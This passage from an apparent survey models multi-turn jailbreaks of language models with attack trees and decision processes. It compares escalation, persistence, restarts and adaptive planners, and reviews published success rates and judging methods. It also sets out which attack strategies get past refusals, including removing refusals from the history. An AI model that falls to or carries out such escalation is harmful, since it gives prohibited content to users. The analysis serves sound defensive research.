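One of Jordan's control conditions contradicts the first of these claims. The conversation opened with a harmless factual question on the same topic, which the model was expected to answer. In an attack tree for escalation, that answer would count as a completed first step. Yet compliance with the next request fell on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The condition tested only one answered question before one kind of opinion request, which is far from a full escalation, so it does not show that warming up a model generally fails.

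A failed step also changes the conversation, because the refusal stays in the history. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) ran automated five-turn conversations in seven languages with six models from 2024. The attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall, but in only 6.64% of those where the first reply was a refusal. Much of that gap may arise because models presumably refuse the most blatant openings, and those attacks would have been harder to complete even without the refusal in the history.

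Jordan's experiment separates the two explanations better because it keeps the final request the same. After a refusal on an unrelated topic, compliance fell significantly on five of the nine models, by 11.8 to 30.5 points, but rose on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. An earlier refusal therefore acts as a defence on some models and helps the user on others, at least for these opinion requests.

### Partial answers and unlimited wordings

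Buldas and colleagues assign the attacker's full gain to every node of the tree, because they found it very hard to say what share of that gain an attacker has after completing only part of an attack. With a chat model, the same difficulty arises even at a single leaf. The judge in Nguyen and colleagues' test followed a published rubric that rates an answer's specificity s and convincingness c from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, any other answer scores (s + c − 2)/8, and a score above 0.5 counts as success. An answer rated 3 and 3 scores 0.5 and fails, while one rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and passes, though the two may be about equally useful to an attacker.

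An attacker may get nothing useful even when the model does not refuse. In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when judged only by the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by the rubric. They read the selected replies from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

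Partial answers matter for defence because the attacker keeps them, as in task splitting. An attacker who receives half of what they asked for can then request only the other half, so marking the step as failed in the tree understates their progress.

The last assumption is that the leaves can be listed. The formal definition in *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (2022) requires a finite set of nodes. But a message with twenty words, each with one acceptable synonym, has more than a million wordings. The analyst therefore has to let a leaf stand for a kind of message, and its true difficulty is the difficulty of the most effective wording anyone could write. Testing finds only the most effective wording so far, so the measured difficulty can fall later even if the model doesn't change.

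Deciding which messages belong to the same leaf also takes some thought. Jordan had 265 refused requests for usable content rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then answered 263 of them on every try. A leaf defined by topic would group each original request with its rewrite, although the two would give the user quite different things, and a defence built on that leaf would block many harmless questions.

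### Retries and restarts

A small calculation shows how failed steps affect the average number of messages an attacker needs. The attacker must complete an ordered AND of three steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.5. We assume for now that all tries are independent.

If the attacker can retry only the step that failed, each step takes 1/0.5 = 2 messages on average, and the attack takes 6. If every failure forces a restart, the attacker always sends the first message of a run, sends the second with probability p₁ and the third with probability p₁p₂. A run therefore takes 1 + p₁ + p₁p₂ = 1.75 messages on average. It succeeds with probability p₁p₂p₃ = 1/8, so the attacker needs eight runs on average, and the expected total is

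(1 + p₁ + p₁p₂) / (p₁p₂p₃) = 1.75 / 0.125 = 14.

Suppose an attack has three steps, and each message has a 50% chance of completing the next one, like a coin toss. An attacker who can retry a failed step needs three heads in total, while one who must restart after a failure needs three in a row. With six messages, the first attacker succeeds about 66% of the time and the second about 31%.

Now let the defender halve the chance of success at one step:

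| Chances of success at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Messages with retries | Messages with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 8 | 28 |

The position of the defence makes no difference if the attacker can retry a failed step, as in the plain tree, but a late defence makes more work for an attacker who has to restart. After each failure at the third step, the attacker has to repeat two steps that had already worked. This advantage of late defence doesn't depend on how easily a monitor can recognise the attack.

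The advantage is fairly modest, though, and it depends on what limits the attacker. In each of the last three rows, the attacker needs 16 conversations on average. Only their average length differs, from 1.375 messages when the first step is the hard one to 1.75 when the third is. A late defence is therefore no better than an early one against an attacker who can open only a limited number of conversations.

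Preventing retries raises the attacker's expected number of attempts from 6 to 14 without making any step harder on the first try, whereas halving the chance of success at one step while still allowing retries raises it only to 8. A system could prevent retries by remaining wary after a refusal or by closing the conversation. But if the interface lets users edit an earlier message and generate a new reply, the refusal disappears from the history and the expected number of attempts falls back to 6. Developers who connect their own software to a model often send the history themselves and can leave the refusal out. For this defence to be dependable, the record of a refusal has to be stored where the attacker can't edit it.

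All of these totals assume independence, which the earlier experiments give good reason to doubt. An attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer messages than the table shows. An attacker will need more if a refusal counts against them in the next conversation.

### Attackers who choose the next step

Researchers noticed long ago that attackers react to what happens. In *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, Jürgenson and Willemson objected that existing calculations assumed the attacker launched all the steps at the same time. In their model, the attacker fixes an order in advance, tries the steps one at a time, skips any that can no longer affect the result, and stops once the outcome is certain.

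One of Jürgenson and Willemson's example trees has four steps. The attacker needs the second and the fourth, plus either the first or the third. An attacker who tries them in order can stop if the second fails and skip the third if the first succeeds. With an invented 50% chance of success for each step, this attacker tries 2.6 steps on average instead of four, while the chance of the whole attack succeeding stays at 19%. Jürgenson and Willemson prove that an attacker who adapts this way never has a lower expected profit than one who launches every step at once, and has a strictly higher one whenever each step costs something. An analysis that ignores adaptation therefore makes attacks look less profitable than they are.

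Earlier researchers considered a fully adaptive attacker, who can choose any next step after seeing each result, "too complicated to analyse" with the methods they had. Later models of attack trees allow such attackers, but calculate an upper limit on their profit instead of the exact figure. If that limit is negative, no strategy is profitable, provided the tree includes every reasonable attack.

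A further extension lets the attacker repeat failed steps without limit. A step that costs c per try and succeeds with probability p then costs c/p on average, and the analyst can write that on the leaf as an ordinary cost. The three steps in the table's first row become three leaves that cost 2 each, and Schneier's sum gives the correct total of 6. Effort therefore accumulates from step to step, and the sum is the right rule for an AND node, rather than the weakest link, as long as a failed try leaves the attacker exactly where they were. A refusal that stays in the conversation violates that condition.

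### Repairs that keep the tree

The analyst can fix several of the violations by improving only the leaves. For sampled answers, the analyst can replace the single value with a curve of the chance of success for each number of tries, or with an average cost if tries don't affect each other. For partial answers, the analyst can draw "some useful detail" and "a complete answer" as separate goals and calculate each. Unlimited wordings are harder to handle, but the analyst can use one leaf for each kind of message, with a dated value from a determined search, as long as nobody treats that value as final.

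Representing dependence between steps requires a somewhat richer diagram than an attack tree. The survey by Kordy and colleagues describes Bayesian attack graphs, in which each node has a table giving its chance of success for every combination of outcomes at the nodes it depends on. An analyst could record that a final request works 60% of the time after a successful second step and 5% of the time otherwise. The analyst could also represent a step that backfires by entering a lower chance after success than after failure. In that case, the rule that succeeding at more steps never hurts the attack no longer holds, and shortcuts that rely on it no longer work.

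Attack trees and Bayesian attack graphs cannot show a restart, which returns the attacker to an earlier node, because they are acyclic and their arrows never lead back. The analyst could draw a fresh copy of the diagram for each attempt, but the drawing would then grow with the number of attempts the attacker can make. According to Kordy and colleagues, the lack of loops also keeps the calculations manageable, because the number of states often explodes in models based on general graphs with cycles.

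*Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (2022) distinguishes two readings of an attack tree. Under the first, the attack is possible if some favourable sequence of events leads to the goal. Under the second, the attacker needs a strategy that reaches the goal however the other side responds. A transcript of a successful jailbreak shows only that the attack is possible in the first sense, because it does not reveal whether the attacker had a plan for every refusal or was lucky with the model's replies.

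### The conversation as a decision process

A Markov decision process can represent loops directly. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the cost of each action and the probabilities of the states that may follow. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. For a jailbreak, the state must include at least how far the attacker has got and whether the conversation contains a refusal. The best action in each state is the one that minimises the cost of the message plus the expected cost from the next state onwards.

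Suppose again that each of the three steps has a 50% chance of success on the first try, but that a refusal lowers the chance at that step to 10% for the rest of the conversation. A restart resets every step to 50%. These numbers are still invented. An attacker who always retries needs an average of 6 messages per step (one first try, then half of the time another ten on average), or 18 in total. Always restarting takes an average of 14, as before. The best strategy is to restart after a refusal at the first or second step and retry after one at the third, which takes 12 messages on average.

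A fixed cost on the third leaf can't reproduce this behaviour, because the value of retrying there depends on the cost of getting back to it. In this example, memory within one conversation can raise the attacker's cost to at most 14, because even if a refusal made every retry hopeless, the attacker could restart each time. To raise it further, the defender has to make the steps harder or carry the memory over into the next conversation.

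A tree can still help to set up such a process. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) starts from trees that combine deliberate attacks with accidental failures, then uses a decision process to calculate the trade-off between a system's reliability and the cost of attacking it. It tests the method on an oil pipeline. An analyst of jailbreaks could likewise use the tree to list the sub-goals and model retries, restarts and refusals in the decision process.

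Strictly speaking, every different history is a different state, so the number of states is a problem. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) convert each history into a list of numbers and group similar histories into a few clusters. They then calculate a guaranteed minimum for the probability that a conversation stays safe for k turns. The crudest guarantee takes p, the probability that the next turn stays safe in the least safe state, and raises it to the power k. With p = 0.95, the guaranteed minimum is only about 60% for ten turns and 36% for twenty. They prove that this figure is exact for a system with no memory, where each turn is independent of the earlier ones. In other systems the true probability may be considerably higher, and calculating the guarantee cluster by cluster can bring it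 closer to that probability.

The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee covers only attackers who change a few characters in a given message, whereas escalation changes what the messages mean. Liu and colleagues also ran escalating attacks, and the models stayed safe more often than the guaranteed minimum. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee safety against escalation.

*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025, revised from a 2010 manuscript) considers an attack that passes through intermediate steps, with a defender who can respond at those steps or reset the system afterwards. Even with perfect detection, responding during the attack can be the worse policy in the long run, because the burden of constant countermeasures may outweigh the damage from occasional security failures. For a chat service, that burden would be the interruption of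 harmless conversations. The balance is different where a single failure would be catastrophic, and a reset can't undo a leaked answer.

A defender also has to infer the state from the text alone. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a monitor that keeps a running summary of each session, including how far the topic has drifted, what the model has disclosed and whether its refusals are getting softer. A defence can then treat two conversations differently even when they have reached the same request, which a fixed value on a leaf doesn't allow.

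## Experiments on the order of turns and the number of attempts

Multi-turn jailbreaks often succeed where single requests fail. This could be because a conversation can build up in stages, or because a ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten chances instead of one. A defender should interrupt the sequence if the staging explains their success, but limit the number of attempts if the extra chances explain it. In the second case, it matters much less which turn a defence covers.

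Li and colleagues ran experiments to distinguish between two hypotheses. The "accumulation" hypothesis is that a longer conversation with more requests makes the model less likely to refuse, however the attacker arranges it. The "organization" hypothesis is that the arrangement matters even when the length stays the same.

### Escalation against persistence

For escalation, they used FITD, a published method named after the "foot-in-the-door" technique. It starts with safe requests on a related topic and gradually makes them more sensitive, which is roughly the reverse of the door-in-the-face technique that Jordan tested. They compared it with a single direct request and with persistence, in which the attacker slightly rephrases the same request after each refusal, up to ten times. The 100 goals came from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and each condition was limited to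 ten turns.

| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation | Ten fresh direct requests (calculated upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Escalation's success rate was 35 to 59 percentage points higher than persistence's. With 100 goals, the margin of error on each rate is at most about 10 points, so chance can't explain these gaps. Persistence's rate was only 2 to 6 points higher than that of a single request, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that organising the conversation helps beyond the effect of sending more messages.

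The last column gives a reason to hesitate, although its figures are estimates, not measurements. They apply the retry formula, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, to the direct success rate, as though the attacker had sent the request in ten new conversations. On GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the estimates are almost the same as the measured rates for escalation. They are upper limits because some goals are harder than others. If requests for each goal either always succeeded or always failed, ten attempts would do no better than one, so the true figure for GPT-4o could be anywhere between 12% and 72%.

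The persistence condition can't narrow that range, because all ten attempts take place in one conversation, where every refusal stays in the history. The experiment is good evidence that repeating a request in the same conversation is a poor tactic, but it doesn't compare escalation with starting again. The attacker in this condition also changes only a few words between attempts, and anyone with ten tries would probably change more.

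### Rising, repeated and random order

A second experiment kept the number of turns fixed and varied their order. Before the final prohibited question, the attacker asked auxiliary questions, each labelled by how malicious it was. Li and colleagues arranged these in rising order of malice, reused only mild ones, or mixed the levels in random order. They tested 50 final questions on seven open models.

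| Model | Rising order | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues report that rising order had the highest success rate on every model, though it tied with repetition on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. They also write that the gap was widest on well-defended models such as ChatGLM and Llama-3, but on ChatGLM rising order beat repetition by only 8 percentage points and random order by 14, or four and seven questions out of 50.

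With samples this small, a difference of less than about 18 points in the middle of the range means little. By that standard, rising order clearly beat repetition on only two of the seven models, Llama-3 and Gemma-2-9B, and clearly beat random order on only three, Llama-3 and the two Vicunas.

The pattern itself also differed among the seven models, not only its strength. On the Vicunas, the attack worked with mild questions alone, without escalation, but a random mixture made it almost ineffective. One likely reason is that a very malicious question came too early and the refusal stayed in the conversation. On Gemma-2-9B, random order did almost as well as rising order and repetition did worse, which suggests that the malicious auxiliary questions helped and their order hardly mattered. On Mistral and Qwen2, almost any version of the attack worked.

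### Success round by round

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues varied only how quickly malice rose between the first and last of four steps. Every version started with the same small increase and ended at the same level, and malice never fell.

On Vicuna-7B, at least 98% of the attacks had succeeded after the first round, and on Vicuna-13B at least 84% had. Each version needed 55 to 62 exchanges in total for the 50 questions on these models, so most attacks ended after one exchange. On Llama-3, the success rate was 0% to 2% after the first round and 20% to 96% after the fourth, depending on the pace. On Gemma-2-9B, it was 4% to 12% after the first round and 38% to 80% at the end.

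The Llama-3 result is the systematization's best evidence that staging affects whether an attack succeeds. Four independent tries, each with a 2% chance of success, would work about 8% of the time, far short of 96%. The number of messages doesn't explain the differences between versions either. On Llama-3, the most successful version used the fewest exchanges (130 in total) and the least successful used the most (625), presumably because an attack stops once it has worked.

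The finer comparisons are harder to trust, though. The first step was identical in all the versions, so the first-round results should have been about the same, but on Mistral they ranged from 38% to 80%, a difference of 21 questions out of 50. Pace can't have caused this, so something else must have varied from run to run, perhaps which auxiliary questions the program drew. Results on ChatGLM were also inconsistent, as a steadily rising sequence succeeded 74% of the time in the experiment on order and 96% in the experiment on pace. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the best pace depends on the model may be right, but noise of this size could produce much the same table.

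More rounds did not always help the attacker. In one version on Qwen2, the success rate fell from 90% in the second round to 10% in the fourth.

### Planning and changing the plan

The remaining experiments in the systematization tested the components of two more elaborate attacks. One of them, ActorAttack, picks several "actors", which are people or things connected with the topic, and asks a chain of questions about each that leads up to the request. Li and colleagues tested it with 400 goals on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. Increasing the number of actors from one to five raised the success rate on all three models, though each added actor raised it by less. With three actors, removing the component that builds the chain of reasoning lowered the success rate substantially. Because more actors mean more attempts, both the arrangement of the questions and the number of attempts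 appear to contribute to the attack's success.

They also built three versions of X-Teaming, a system in which several language models cooperate on an attack, and gave each version seven turns and the same number of retries. The first version followed one fixed plan. The second used an algorithm to choose from a pool of plans based on their previous scores. In the third, a language model read the whole conversation and decided what to do next.

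| Model | One fixed plan | Choice by score | Choice by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

Some of the differences between consecutive versions are within the margin of error for 100 goals, but the versions rank in the same order on all four models. The last version beat the first by 20 to 28 points. An attacker who has a second plan and uses it well is therefore considerably more dangerous than one who follows a script. Li and colleagues changed the supply of plans and the method of choosing between them together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

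### Single messages, sent again or improved

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang et al., August 2025) found that multi-turn attacks are roughly equivalent to trying a single-message attack several times. This result is not directly comparable with the 18% for persistence and 71% for escalation on GPT-4o, which seem to contradict it. Yang and colleagues repeated single-message attacks, whereas the systematization repeated a plain request, slightly reworded, in a conversation that already contained earlier refusals.

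An experiment with a trained attacker also suggests that extra turns are often unnecessary. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to get a target model to produce one of 574 harmful strings. One version of the attacker learned to write a single message, and the other learned to write two, with the target's reply in between.

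On Mistral 0.3-7B, the single-message and two-message versions did equally well, at about 65%. The single message did far better on the other four models, for example 59.5% against 17.6% on Llama 3.1-8B and 96.0% against 30.1% on Qwen3-14B. Some of this gap reflects the difficulty of training the two-message version. Huang and colleagues suggest that a reward at the end is harder to attribute when there are more messages, and that the attacker model may start with a bias towards direct approaches. In another of their tasks, getting a model to retract a correct answer, the two-message version did better on three of the five targets. Their results show that a well-optimised single message can be enough, but they don't rule out that a skilled attacker could benefit from a second turn.

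Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, found that multi-turn attacks often remain effective when condensed into one message. In those cases, the attack didn't depend on the model's earlier replies, although the attacker may have needed a successful conversation to write the condensed message.

*MultiBreak* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It generated single-message attacks for the same goals as its multi-turn conversations, allowed one attempt at each, and found that the conversations exposed more failures. The largest increase, 44.8%, was for six-turn dialogues in one of the five categories where single messages had done worst. Selecting those categories exaggerates the advantage of conversations, because some of them will have scored low by chance. A six-turn dialogue also sent the target six messages in its one attempt, compared with one for a single-message attack.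 *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by setting single-turn attacks to make about as many calls to the target as multi-turn ones.

### Equal budgets and unanimous judges

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published multi-turn attacks under common conditions, using the same attacker model and 159 goals from the public collection HarmBench. Researchers who publish such attacks usually choose their own budget, retry rules and judge.

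Besides FITD and X-Teaming, the experiments tested Crescendo, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker. Crescendo escalates gradually and writes each message in response to the conversation so far. Chain of Attack plans a sequence of messages that move steadily closer to the goal. ActorBreaker comes from the group behind ActorAttack. Every attack had up to five turns. In the generous setting, an attack could make up to 50 exchanges with the target and restart or switch strategy as its designers intended. In the limited setting, it had ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

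They also varied the judge. In one set of results, each attack's usual judge decided what counted as a success. In the other, three judges had to agree, two that answered yes or no and one that scored replies from 1 to 5. These are the results on GPT-4o:

| Attack | Usual judge, 50 exchanges | Usual judge, 10 exchanges | All three judges, 50 exchanges | All three judges, 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
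| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |

The smaller budget more than halved ActorBreaker's success rate and lowered X-Teaming's by 16 percentage points. Both attacks rely on restarting with a different actor or plan. Crescendo did slightly better with fewer exchanges, but the difference of eight goals is probably ordinary variation between runs. Budgets mattered more on a better-defended model. On GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9% with fewer exchanges.

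For some attacks, the judging method affected the success rate more than the budget did. FITD's rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% for the same conversations when all three judges had to agree. With both the judging and the budget controlled, Crescendo rose from fourth to first among the five attacks, and FITD fell from third to last. On GPT-5, no attack exceeded 25.2% under the strict conditions, although Chain of Attack had scored 81.1% under its own conditions.

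Requiring all three judges to agree could make the strict figures too low, because a real success counts as a failure if one judge misses it. The figures could also still be too high, because all three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions. If GPT-4o mistakes a certain kind of reply for a success under all three sets of instructions, those replies will still be counted as successes.

### How much of the 71% is left

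Li and colleagues reported a figure of 71% for FITD on GPT-4o. They used GPT-4o as the judge, with JailbreakBench's standard instructions, and counted scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 as successes. The 86.8% came from a different judge, so it would be wrong to reduce the 71% by the same factor.

The systematization's figure of 71% is probably still too high. In the limited setting, Zhang and colleagues found that Chain of Attack's judge accepted less than half as many of FITD's successes as FITD's own judge did, and that the five-point judge was stricter than both. FITD's own judge gave a success rate of 79.3% on GPT-4o, so the five-point judge's rate was presumably below 40%. The systematization also used a five-point scale, but the goals, attacker models and number of turns differed, which could explain some of the gap. The threshold for success could explain more, because on Zhang and colleagues'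 scale a reply scores 4 if it contains prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfil the request.

A lenient judge would also affect the three conditions unequally. Direct requests and persistence mostly produce flat refusals, which no judge would count as a success. Escalation produces long, cooperative answers on a nearby topic, which judges disagree on. The 71% figure is therefore likely to be inflated, which would exaggerate its gap from 18%. In the worst case, if the true rate for escalation were close to the 17.6% that all three judges accept, its advantage over persistence would disappear.

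The message counts are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues removed a refusal check from the original FITD program for some of their tests because the check sent the target messages that were not included in the normal count. Li and colleagues ran the released program with its default settings, so its ten turns may have required more than ten messages to the target.

The other figures for escalation hold up better. Crescendo still reached 67.3% on GPT-4o with ten exchanges and three judges, much more than the 12% that Li and colleagues measured for direct requests with a single judge. The goals were different, but that is very unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The results on planning also seem fairly reliable, because they come from X-Teaming, which lost only about 15 points on GPT-4o when all three judges had to agree.

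### What makes a good attack, with the budget fixed

Zhang and colleagues then gave Crescendo 20 exchanges with GPT-4o and replaced one of its components at a time with the equivalent from another attack. Replacing the component that writes the messages lowered the success rate substantially. Replacing the component that repairs a failed message, or the one that decides whether to continue or retry, had a more moderate effect.

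The two attacks with the best message-writers, Crescendo and X-Teaming, compose each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three write the sequence in advance. This fits the systematization, which found that a planner that reads the conversation does better than a fixed plan. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the others, because Zhang and colleagues limited ActorBreaker to one actor and Chain of Attack to one planned sequence to make the parts interchangeable, and variety was a large part of those attacks' appeal.

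In another test relevant to resampling, Zhang and colleagues ran whole attacks up to 15 times on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, each time leaving out the goals already achieved. X-Teaming gave its message-writer a different strategy for every run, while Crescendo kept the same strategy but had enough randomness that no two conversations were alike. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming improved more gradually, but they ended up at about the same level.

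The similarity of messages from different runs may explain this. Zhang and colleagues measured it on a scale where a higher number means more alike. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming's opening messages were more varied than Crescendo's (0.77 against 0.81), but the averages over all turns were almost equal (0.81 and 0.82). Conversations that began with different plans moved towards similar requests, perhaps because they all had the same goal. So repeated attempts do help the attacker, at least when each attempt restarts the whole conversation. This is close to what Yang and colleagues found for single messages, and very different from the 2 to 6 points gained by persisting within one conversation.

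### Older, smaller and newer models

Most of the models in the experiment on order are now mainly of historical interest. Vicuna, Mistral, ChatGLM, Qwen2, Llama-3 and Gemma 2 come from 2023 and 2024, and those with a size in their names have 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small for a chat model. When an attack succeeds on 98% of goals in the first round, the experiment provides little evidence about staging because there was hardly any resistance. The four models in the comparison with persistence are from 2024.

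Zhang and colleagues tested a combination of Crescendo and X-Teaming on 21 models, using only the five-point judge. The attack succeeded on 99.4% of goals with Ministral 3 8B and 84.3% with GPT-4o, but on 38.7% with GPT-5, 24.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures for commercial models may also reflect safeguards around the models. Newer models aren't always safer, since the attack succeeded on 86.2% of goals with Gemini 3 Flash.

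The most recent figures come from *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026). They ran X-Teaming for five turns on the same 159 HarmBench goals, then gave every failed attack five more turns. An attack counted as a success only if a GPT-4o judge gave it the top score of 5. The last column shows the final success rate when the attacker continued in the same conversation.

| Model | After five turns | After five more turns |
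|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% |

Doubling the number of turns from five to ten let attacks achieve more goals on every model, but the second five turns added less than the first five. On GPT-5.6 Luna, attacks achieved 14% of the goals in the first five turns and about 10% of the remaining goals in the next five. This drop would be expected if attacks achieve the easier goals first.

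Wei and colleagues also tried returning to the best point of the failed conversation before using the extra turns. Dropping only the turns after that point raised the average gain slightly, from 8.8 to 10.5 points. Starting a new conversation with just the later messages needed to reach the same point again raised it to 17.4, which is consistent with the idea that old history hinders an attack. But finding those messages means replaying parts of the conversation, which gives the attack extra chances to succeed, and Wei and colleagues say that the method isn't meant to save queries. The results therefore only partly separate the benefit of a cleaner history from that of more attempts.

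### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less once repeated requests within a conversation are separated from fresh attempts. Repeating a request in the same conversation adds very little, at least on the four models where Li and colleagues tried it. Fresh attempts can add a lot, whether the attacker repeats a single message or a whole conversation. Escalation works much better than repeating a request in the same conversation, and on Llama-3 it produced a result that a few repetitions of its first step could not have. It is still unclear whether escalation works better than an equal number of fresh, well-written single messages. Settling this would take an experiment that compares the two using the same goals, the same number of messages to the target and the same strict judge. Neither the systematization nor *MT-JailBench* includes one.

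A model that keeps refusing throughout a conversation already handles a persistent attacker quite well, but only account limits or memory that carries over between conversations would reduce how often the attacker can start again in a new one.

If escalation is an ordered AND, changing the order should make it fail. Llama-3 came closest to this, with success dropping from 82% to 48%, but the attack still worked almost half the time. On Mistral, the order made no difference. The Vicuna models showed the largest drop, yet repeated mild questions worked as well on them as escalating ones, so the attack did not need the intermediate steps. A better explanation is that some questions hurt the attack when they come early. The test was also looser than the prediction requires, because the random condition drew its own questions instead of shuffling those from a successful conversation, and the prohibited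 request always came last.

The evidence on alternative routes is more consistent. Attacks that rely on switching lost the most when Zhang and colleagues forbade restarts, and X-Teaming improved when it had more plans and a better way to choose among them. These experiments can't confirm that defending one route will push attackers onto another, because none of them defended a route and then let the attacker respond. They do suggest that attackers can easily produce alternatives under an OR node. One strategy with some randomness eventually matched a whole list of strategies, so a defender who learns to recognise a particular plan may block only one of many conversations that would have worked.

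## Experiments that remove single turns

One way to find out which turns an attack needed is to take a finished conversation, delete one turn and see whether the outcome changes. This is a more direct test than reordering the attacker's questions, which alters the whole conversation at once and so doesn't show which turns were needed. It tests the attack tree's prediction that an attack fails without a necessary step.

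### Deleting one exchange

*Not All Turns Matter* applies this test to conversations of up to five turns between an automated attacker and a target model. The researchers replaced one earlier exchange (the attacker's message and the model's reply) with a short note that a round of dialogue was missing. They left everything else unchanged, including the attacker's last message, and had the target model answer that message again. A classifier scored the original and new answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.9 counted as a successful attack.

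| Original attack | After the deletion | Share of deleted exchanges | What an AND node predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Fails | 47.1% | 100%, if the attack had no idle turns |
| Succeeded | Still succeeds | 52.9% | 0%, if the attack had no idle turns |
| Failed | Still fails | 94.1% | 100% |
| Failed | Succeeds | 5.9% | 0% |

An exchange is *necessary* if deleting it alone makes a successful attack fail, and *redundant* if the attack still succeeds. Redundant exchanges may be idle turns that carry out no step of the attack, so finding them doesn't refute the AND node. But it is evidence against the view that a defender could stop a successful jailbreak by blocking any one of its messages.

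The results for failed attacks are a stricter test of the attack-tree model. In a plain attack tree, completing a step never hurts the attacker, so deleting a step cannot make a failed attack succeed. Yet 5.9% of failed attacks succeeded after an exchange was deleted, apparently because that exchange had been holding the attack back. This violation of the model is small and may not be real.

### How much of this could be noise

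The target models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word. This removes most of the randomness, but any change to the text can still move a borderline answer over the threshold, whatever the deleted exchange contained. *Not All Turns Matter* reports no control for this, such as inserting the note about missing dialogue without deleting anything.

Suppose that a fifth of the successful attacks would fail after any edit. A fifth of the unnecessary exchanges would then look necessary, and the true share of necessary exchanges, x, would be about 34% rather than the observed 47.1%, from x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.471. Even less noise would explain the whole 5.9% for the failed attacks, since only one in seventeen of them would have to succeed after an arbitrary edit.

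Other replay experiments suggest that the worry is realistic. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) replayed 182 conversations that had ended in an unsafe answer, keeping the user's messages unchanged and regenerating the replies. The judge that labelled the original conversations rated only 99 of the replays unsafe, and a second judge rated 51 unsafe. These replays used several random seeds and regenerated more than the last answer, so they could vary more than a single answer regenerated at temperature 0.

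Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied ordinary tasks such as coding and arithmetic at temperature 0. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged" and regenerated what followed. They then took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. Only 43 of the 60 effects (71.7%) stayed in the same class (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs. Effects chosen for their size are especially likely to shrink on repetition, so the typical effect may be more stable than this.

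Keeping the rest of the conversation fixed also causes errors. The later replies stay as the model first wrote them, so they may still contain material from the deleted exchange, which makes that exchange look less necessary than it was. The attacker also wrote the last message for the full conversation. If that message refers back to the deleted exchange, the attack may fail only because the model can't tell what the message refers to, which makes the exchange look necessary. The researchers describe the test as an approximate guide to a turn's contribution, not a measure of exact causation.

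### Turns that stand in for each other

An exchange can also look redundant because another one serves the same purpose. Suppose a conversation has three exchanges, A, B and C, before the prohibited request. A and B supply the same context, C is small talk, and the request works as long as either A or B is present.

| Deleted | Does the attack still work? |
|---|---|
| A | Yes |
| B | Yes |
| C | Yes |
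| A and B | No |
| A and C | Yes |
| B and C | Yes |

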